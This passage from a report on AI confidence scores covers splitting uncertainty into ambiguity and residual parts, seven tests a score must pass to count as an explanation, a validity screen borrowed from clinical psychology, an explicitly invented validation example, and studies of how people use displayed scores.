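A model can also be uncertain because the question is ambiguous, in which case neither a second attempt nor a search tool is the obvious remedy. Subhnil and colleagues mention a recent account by Taparia and colleagues that separates three sources of uncertainty: ambiguous input, gaps in knowledge and randomness in how the model samples its answer. They consider their near misses closest to sampling randomness.

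One way to measure the effect of ambiguity is to clarify the question and see how much uncertainty remains. If $Y$ is the answer and $R$ is the intended reading of the question, the total uncertainty divides into

$$H(Y) = I(Y;R) + H(Y \mid R)$$

The first part is the uncertainty that a clarification would remove on average, and the second is what would be left.

Suppose someone asks who won the final at a tournament that had both a men's and a women's final, and the two readings are equally likely. One model answers "Smith" 90% of the time for the men's final and "Jones" 90% of the time for the women's. Another chooses between the two names at random for either final. Both models answer "Smith" half the time overall, so each has a total uncertainty of 1 bit.

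| | Removed by clarifying | Left after clarifying |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Second model | 0 bits | 1 bit |

A system should ask the first user which final they mean. For the second model, that question would waste time, and looking up the result would be more useful. A single score based on the overall probabilities would be 0.5 in both cases, so the split provides information that the score lacks.

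The second part still mixes missing knowledge with randomness in sampling, and separating them would take another test, such as supplying the relevant fact. The method also depends on finding the right readings. If the developer forgets the women's final, the first model's uncertainty will look like missing knowledge. For images, the equivalent of a clarification might be a better photograph, which a system can't always obtain.

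Like other measures of uncertainty, the split can't detect a confident error. If a third model answers "Smith" every time for both finals, both parts of the split are zero, even if Smith lost.

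## What tests should a score pass before it counts as an explanation?

Explaining a failure by the change that would have prevented it applies the interventionist account of explanation from the philosophy of science. According to Woodward (1997), an explanation must show how the outcome would have changed under different conditions, not just that the outcome was to be expected. A confidence score of 0.3 can show that a wrong answer was to be expected, but not what would have made the answer right.

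The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a man who takes birth-control pills and doesn't become pregnant. He wouldn't have become pregnant without the pills either, so they don't explain why he isn't pregnant. In the same way, blur doesn't explain a wrong answer about the cone and the car if the model gives the same answer to a sharp photograph. The change made in such a test must also affect the outcome only through the factor being tested. If the sharp photograph was taken from another angle and the answer improves, either difference could be responsible.

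Explanations can have a limited range. Hooke's law describes how a spring responds to stretching, but only if the stretch is small enough. Similarly, blur might explain one model's errors but hardly any of another's.

An explanation can also be convincing without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with the model's reasoning. So neither users' approval nor their better decisions are evidence that an explanation is faithful.

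### Seven tests

The tests below apply these standards to a confidence score or to a diagnostic tool built on one or more scores. The developer should choose the pass marks before seeing the results.

| Test | Pass condition | Claim that a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stability | The same answers keep nearly the same ranking when the prompt's wording or the output format changes | The score depends on the answer more than on the prompt |
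| 2. Separation | Right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones on new cases | Low-scoring answers are more likely to be wrong |
| 3. Failure type | Among wrong answers, the score improves on predictions from the dataset, difficulty and answer length | The error is probably of this type |
| 4. Selective response | The score changes when someone plants or removes one cause, but not after other changes | The score responds to this cause |
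| 5. Location | The tool finds the faulty step more often than a simple rule does, judged against an independent reference | The error probably arose at this step |
| 6. Repair | Repairs chosen from the diagnosis work better than one generic repair | The diagnosis helps to correct errors |
| 7. Transfer | The results hold for a new model or site without refitting | The claim applies there too |

Stability, separation and transfer are enough to justify using a score for routing, if the developer has also measured how well the alternative handles the cases sent to it. Diagnosis requires more. A tool that names only the type of error needs to pass test 3 but can skip test 5, and a claim about cause depends mainly on tests 4 and 6.

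The first test is whether the score is stable, because that affects how to interpret the other results. In Kim and Kang's experiment, changing the text before an answer reversed some comparisons between scores, which shows how easily an effect of the prompt can be mistaken for a property of the model. If blurring a photograph lowers a score but rewording the question does too, a lower score is poor evidence of blur.

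Separation needs its own test because good calibration doesn't guarantee it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which a developer uses a well-calibrated score to reduce the error rate from 25% to 5%, but the system has to discard more than half of its valid answers to do so.

Tests 3 and 5 include comparisons because simple information can do surprisingly well. The dataset's name alone predicted most of HalluPrism's labels, and a rule based only on length matched a trained probe at finding the point of no recovery.

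An ordinary confidence score is unlikely to pass test 4 for any cause. A score that fell for blurred cones but not for reversed relations would be worse at detecting reversed relations. The Trajectory-Grounding Score covers part of the test, since it measures whether confidence drops after someone inserts an error, but not whether the drop depends on the kind of error.

### A screen borrowed from clinical psychology

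Some confidence scores fail so badly at separation that further testing is pointless. Clinical psychologists have a similar problem with personality questionnaires. If a patient answers "true" to every item, the answers show a habit of responding but little about the patient's personality, so questionnaires such as the MMPI-3 include validity scales to detect such patterns. In *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli (2026) adapts these scales to language models without claiming that models have personalities or feel doubt.

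The main test covered 20 models and 452 questions with two possible answers each. After answering, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced these counts:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 411 | 23 |
| Withdrawn | 17 | 1 |

The screen calculates five numbers from such a table:

- L is the share of wrong answers that the model kept, here 23/24, or 0.96.
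- Fp is the share of right answers that it withdrew, here 17/428, or 0.04.
- RBS is the withdrawal rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones. It should be clearly negative, but here it is −0.002.
- TRIN is the share of the more common response, here 434/452, or 0.96. A value of 0.95 or more triggers a warning but doesn't decide the verdict, because an accurate model has good reason to keep most of its answers.
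- The correlation $r$ between keeping an answer and being right is 0.002 here, which is practically zero.

A signal is Invalid if L is at least 0.95, Fp is at least 0.50, or RBS is above zero, provided the confidence interval is narrow enough to support that finding. It is Valid only if the whole interval for RBS is below zero. Most signals in between are Indeterminate, including Gemini 3.1 Pro's, because 24 errors are too few to establish that it keeps nearly all its wrong answers. Even a model that kept every wrong answer would have to make at least 35 errors before its signal could be called Invalid on that ground.

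Fifteen models were rated Valid, four Indeterminate and one Invalid. The Invalid model, DeepSeek-R1, withdrew 95% of its right answers. Two of the Indeterminate models, Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept almost all their answers. The other two, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano, showed no such extreme pattern, but their choices to keep or withdraw an answer had no detectable relation to whether it was right.

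The screen's verdicts are tentative. When Cacioli applied the screen to random halves of the questions, only 6 of the 20 models got their original verdict at least 90% of the time. Cacioli also chose some of the screen's rules using the same data, so it still needs to be tested on new models.

The verdicts also didn't carry over to stated confidence on the general-knowledge questions in MMLU. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77 there, while three Gemma 3 models that passed the screen scored between 0.50 and 0.57. Across all 20 models, the correlation between $r$ and the AUROC on MMLU was −0.07. Developers should therefore screen the exact prompt, task and threshold the system will use.

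A score can also be rated Valid when it is barely better than chance. Gemma 3 12B's stated confidence was Valid at a threshold of 95 out of 100, although its AUROC was only 0.505. At a threshold of 50, stated confidence usually failed the screen because most models rarely gave a confidence below 50.

The screen detects defects in the score, not the causes of the model's errors. It rated DeepSeek-R1 Invalid because the model withdraws too many answers, even though it got 446 of the 452 questions right. Another prompt or threshold might make its confidence more useful but wouldn't explain the six wrong answers.

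Sometimes the defect is in the software that records the score. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026), Cacioli reported that DeepSeek-R1's confidence was inverted, with only 11% of its most confident tenth of answers correct. Cacioli has since withdrawn this result. The model had declined to answer 71 questions, and the software had recorded each refusal as a wrong answer with the highest confidence.

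### A worked validation design

Suppose a developer has a tool for explaining a vision-language model's errors about spatial relations. It scores each wrong answer for blur, a misleading question and faulty reasoning, and names the cause with the highest score. These scores have already passed the stability test, and the model's ordinary confidence score identifies answers likely to be wrong. All the numbers in this example are invented.

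**Planted causes.** The developer starts with questions the model answers correctly and makes three edits to each case. One edit blurs part of the photograph, one adds a sentence to the question, and one rewrites a step of the model's reasoning before the model continues to an answer. Only one edit in each case is harmful. A harmful edit blurs the cone rather than the empty road, adds a false hint rather than a true remark, or reverses the relation rather than rephrasing it. Because every case has all three edits, the tool can't identify the cause just by noticing which part changed.

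The developer also makes a version of each case with three harmless edits and runs both versions several times. The developer keeps a case only if the model is usually right with the harmless edits and usually wrong with the harmful one. This leaves 300 failures with known causes, 100 of each kind, none of which the developer used to build the tool.

Compared with the harmless version, blurring the cone raises the blur score by 0.35 on average and the other two scores by no more than 0.05, so the response is selective. If all three scores had risen by 0.35, the tool would have detected a problem without identifying its cause.

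**Confusion table.** The table shows which cause the tool named for each of the 300 failures.

| Planted cause | Named blur | Named misleading question | Named faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| Misleading question | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Faulty reasoning | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The tool is right in 180 cases, or 60%. Guessing would give 33%, but a fairer baseline is a classifier that uses the question's type and difficulty, the answer's length and the ordinary confidence score. Suppose this baseline is right in 135 cases, or 45%. If the tool alone is right in 90 cases and the baseline alone in 45, the tool's 15-point advantage has a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 22 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

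The equal numbers of failures from each cause may make the tool look more useful than it is in practice. Its diagnosis of blur is correct in 70 of 110 cases, or 64%. But if blur caused only 10% of ordinary failures, and the other two causes 45% each, that diagnosis would be correct only 28% of the time. The developer therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how common each cause is.

**Location.** The developer knows which reasoning step contains the reversed relation, so the tool's answer can be checked independently. If the tool finds the step in 52 of the 100 cases and a rule based on length finds it in 38, the tool has some ability to locate this kind of error. The result wouldn't show that it can locate other kinds.

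The last part of the design is a repair trial on 1,200 ordinary answers with low confidence scores, half of them wrong, because planted errors may differ from ordinary ones. The developer randomly divides the answers into three groups. In the first group, the model gets a general instruction to check its work. In the other two, it gets one of three specific repairs: a sharper photograph, an instruction to ignore claims in the question, or an instruction to check the relation again. The tool chooses the repair in the second group, and the repair is chosen at random in the third.

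| Repair | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instruction | 40 of 200 | 16 of 200 | 56.0% |
| Specific repair, chosen at random | 36 of 200 | 10 of 200 | 56.5% |
| Specific repair, chosen by the tool | 70 of 200 | 10 of 200 | 65.0% |

The tool's choices beat the general instruction by 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 16. The random group, which the HalluPrism trial lacked, shows that the gain comes from matching repairs to cases.

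A successful repair trial doesn't prove that the tool identifies the right causes. For example, the tool might output "blur" whenever an object is small, and a sharper photograph might help with small objects whether or not they are blurred, so the design also needs the planted causes. Conversely, a tool could recognise planted causes perfectly but fail the repair trial because ordinary errors usually have other causes.

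Finally, the developer checks whether the tool transfers by repeating the tests on a second vision-language model without adjusting the tool. If the tool is right in 46% of planted failures on the second model and the baseline in 44%, the developer has no good evidence that the tool diagnoses that model's errors, but can still claim that it partly diagnoses the first model's. This may not matter to a developer who only wants to use the tool with the first model.

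### What people do with a score

Many systems show the score to a person and leave the diagnosis to them, but experiments suggest that a warning often isn't enough to help people find the error.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had 72 people predict whether someone's annual income was above $50,000, using details such as age and occupation. Participants made their own prediction, then decided whether to use an AI system's instead. Some saw a confidence score, given as how many times out of 10 the AI was right in similar cases.

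Participants who saw the score relied on the AI more when its confidence was high, which was sensible because the scores were well calibrated. But seeing the score did not make their final predictions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were difficult for both the AI and the participants. The AI was more accurate than the participants at every level of confidence, so even when a low score led them to rightly doubt a prediction, they usually had no better one to replace it with.

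Another nine participants saw a chart of how much each detail contributed to the AI's prediction. It had no detectable effect on when they trusted the AI or how accurate they were, but nine people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

People also find it hard to judge reliability from a language model's own explanations. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated the chance that a model's answer was right. When they read the models' default explanations, their estimates separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' token-based confidence, which participants didn't see, reached 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at recognising errors.

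Steyvers and colleagues then tested explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". When the phrase matched the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers didn't become more accurate. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge. When they rejected the model's answer, their own choice was right only 33% of the time, while the answer they rejected was right 39% of the time.

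A more detailed score might seem more useful because it shows where the model is uncertain. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people who answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Participants saw no uncertainty score, one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or a score for each word. They could also search the internet and follow links.

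None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Scores for individual words made people agree with the model more often. Scores for reasoning steps looked most like a diagnosis. They didn't increase agreement, but they led people to do less of their own checking, which might have revealed an error. The study can't show that the level of detail alone caused these effects, because each display also used a different layout and the word scores came from a different method.

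Evidence from outside the model may help people judge an answer better than the model's own explanation does. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether AI-generated answers were correct. Retrieved passages and explanations written by a language model both made them more efficient without lowering their overall accuracy. The explanations made people rely more on the AI and were associated with missing more of its errors. The passages made people rely on it less, sometimes too little.

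Despite these results, showing scores to people may still be useful. Most of the participants knew little about the subject, whereas a radiologist or an experienced teacher can often correct an answer once a score has drawn attention to it. Zhang and colleagues also expect confidence scores to be more useful when people and AI systems make different mistakes. But in such cases the score only helps people decide where to look, and they still have to diagnose the error themselves.

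### Is the standard too strict?

Few existing scores could pass all seven tests, and a hospital can't wait for a complete explanation of its model's errors. Planting causes takes hundreds of edited cases, and some causes, such as a gap in the training data, are hard to plant. Real failures can also have several causes. If a model answers wrongly only when the cone is blurred and the question contains a false hint, removing either the blur or the hint would prevent the error. A tool that has to name one cause will then look wrong to anyone who chose the other.

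Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar complaint about research on explanations. An explanation simplifies what the model does, so someone can always find a case where the two differ. They call a perfectly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and recommend measuring how faithful an explanation is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. The seven tests can work the same way. A tool that identifies blur well but faulty reasoning badly can still support claims about blur, and the developer can report the error rate with the diagnosis.

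The interventionist standard is also less demanding than some alternatives. It requires only information about what would have prevented the error, whereas many philosophers who study mechanisms want an explanation to describe the parts of a system and how they interact.

Triage doesn't require even that much explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a randomised trial can show that a drug works without revealing how. Similarly, the MASAI trial supported triage by risk score, although the scores didn't explain why screening had missed cancers. A hospital can use such a score if the score separates cases well enough, works for the hospital's own patients and leads to good decisions.

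The message a reviewer sees should claim no more than the score's tests support. A calibrated score is enough to justify "This answer has a 40% chance of being wrong," but "The model may have misread the image" requires evidence that the score can identify the cause of a failure. A reviewer who sees the second message may check the image and overlook a mistake in the reasoning.
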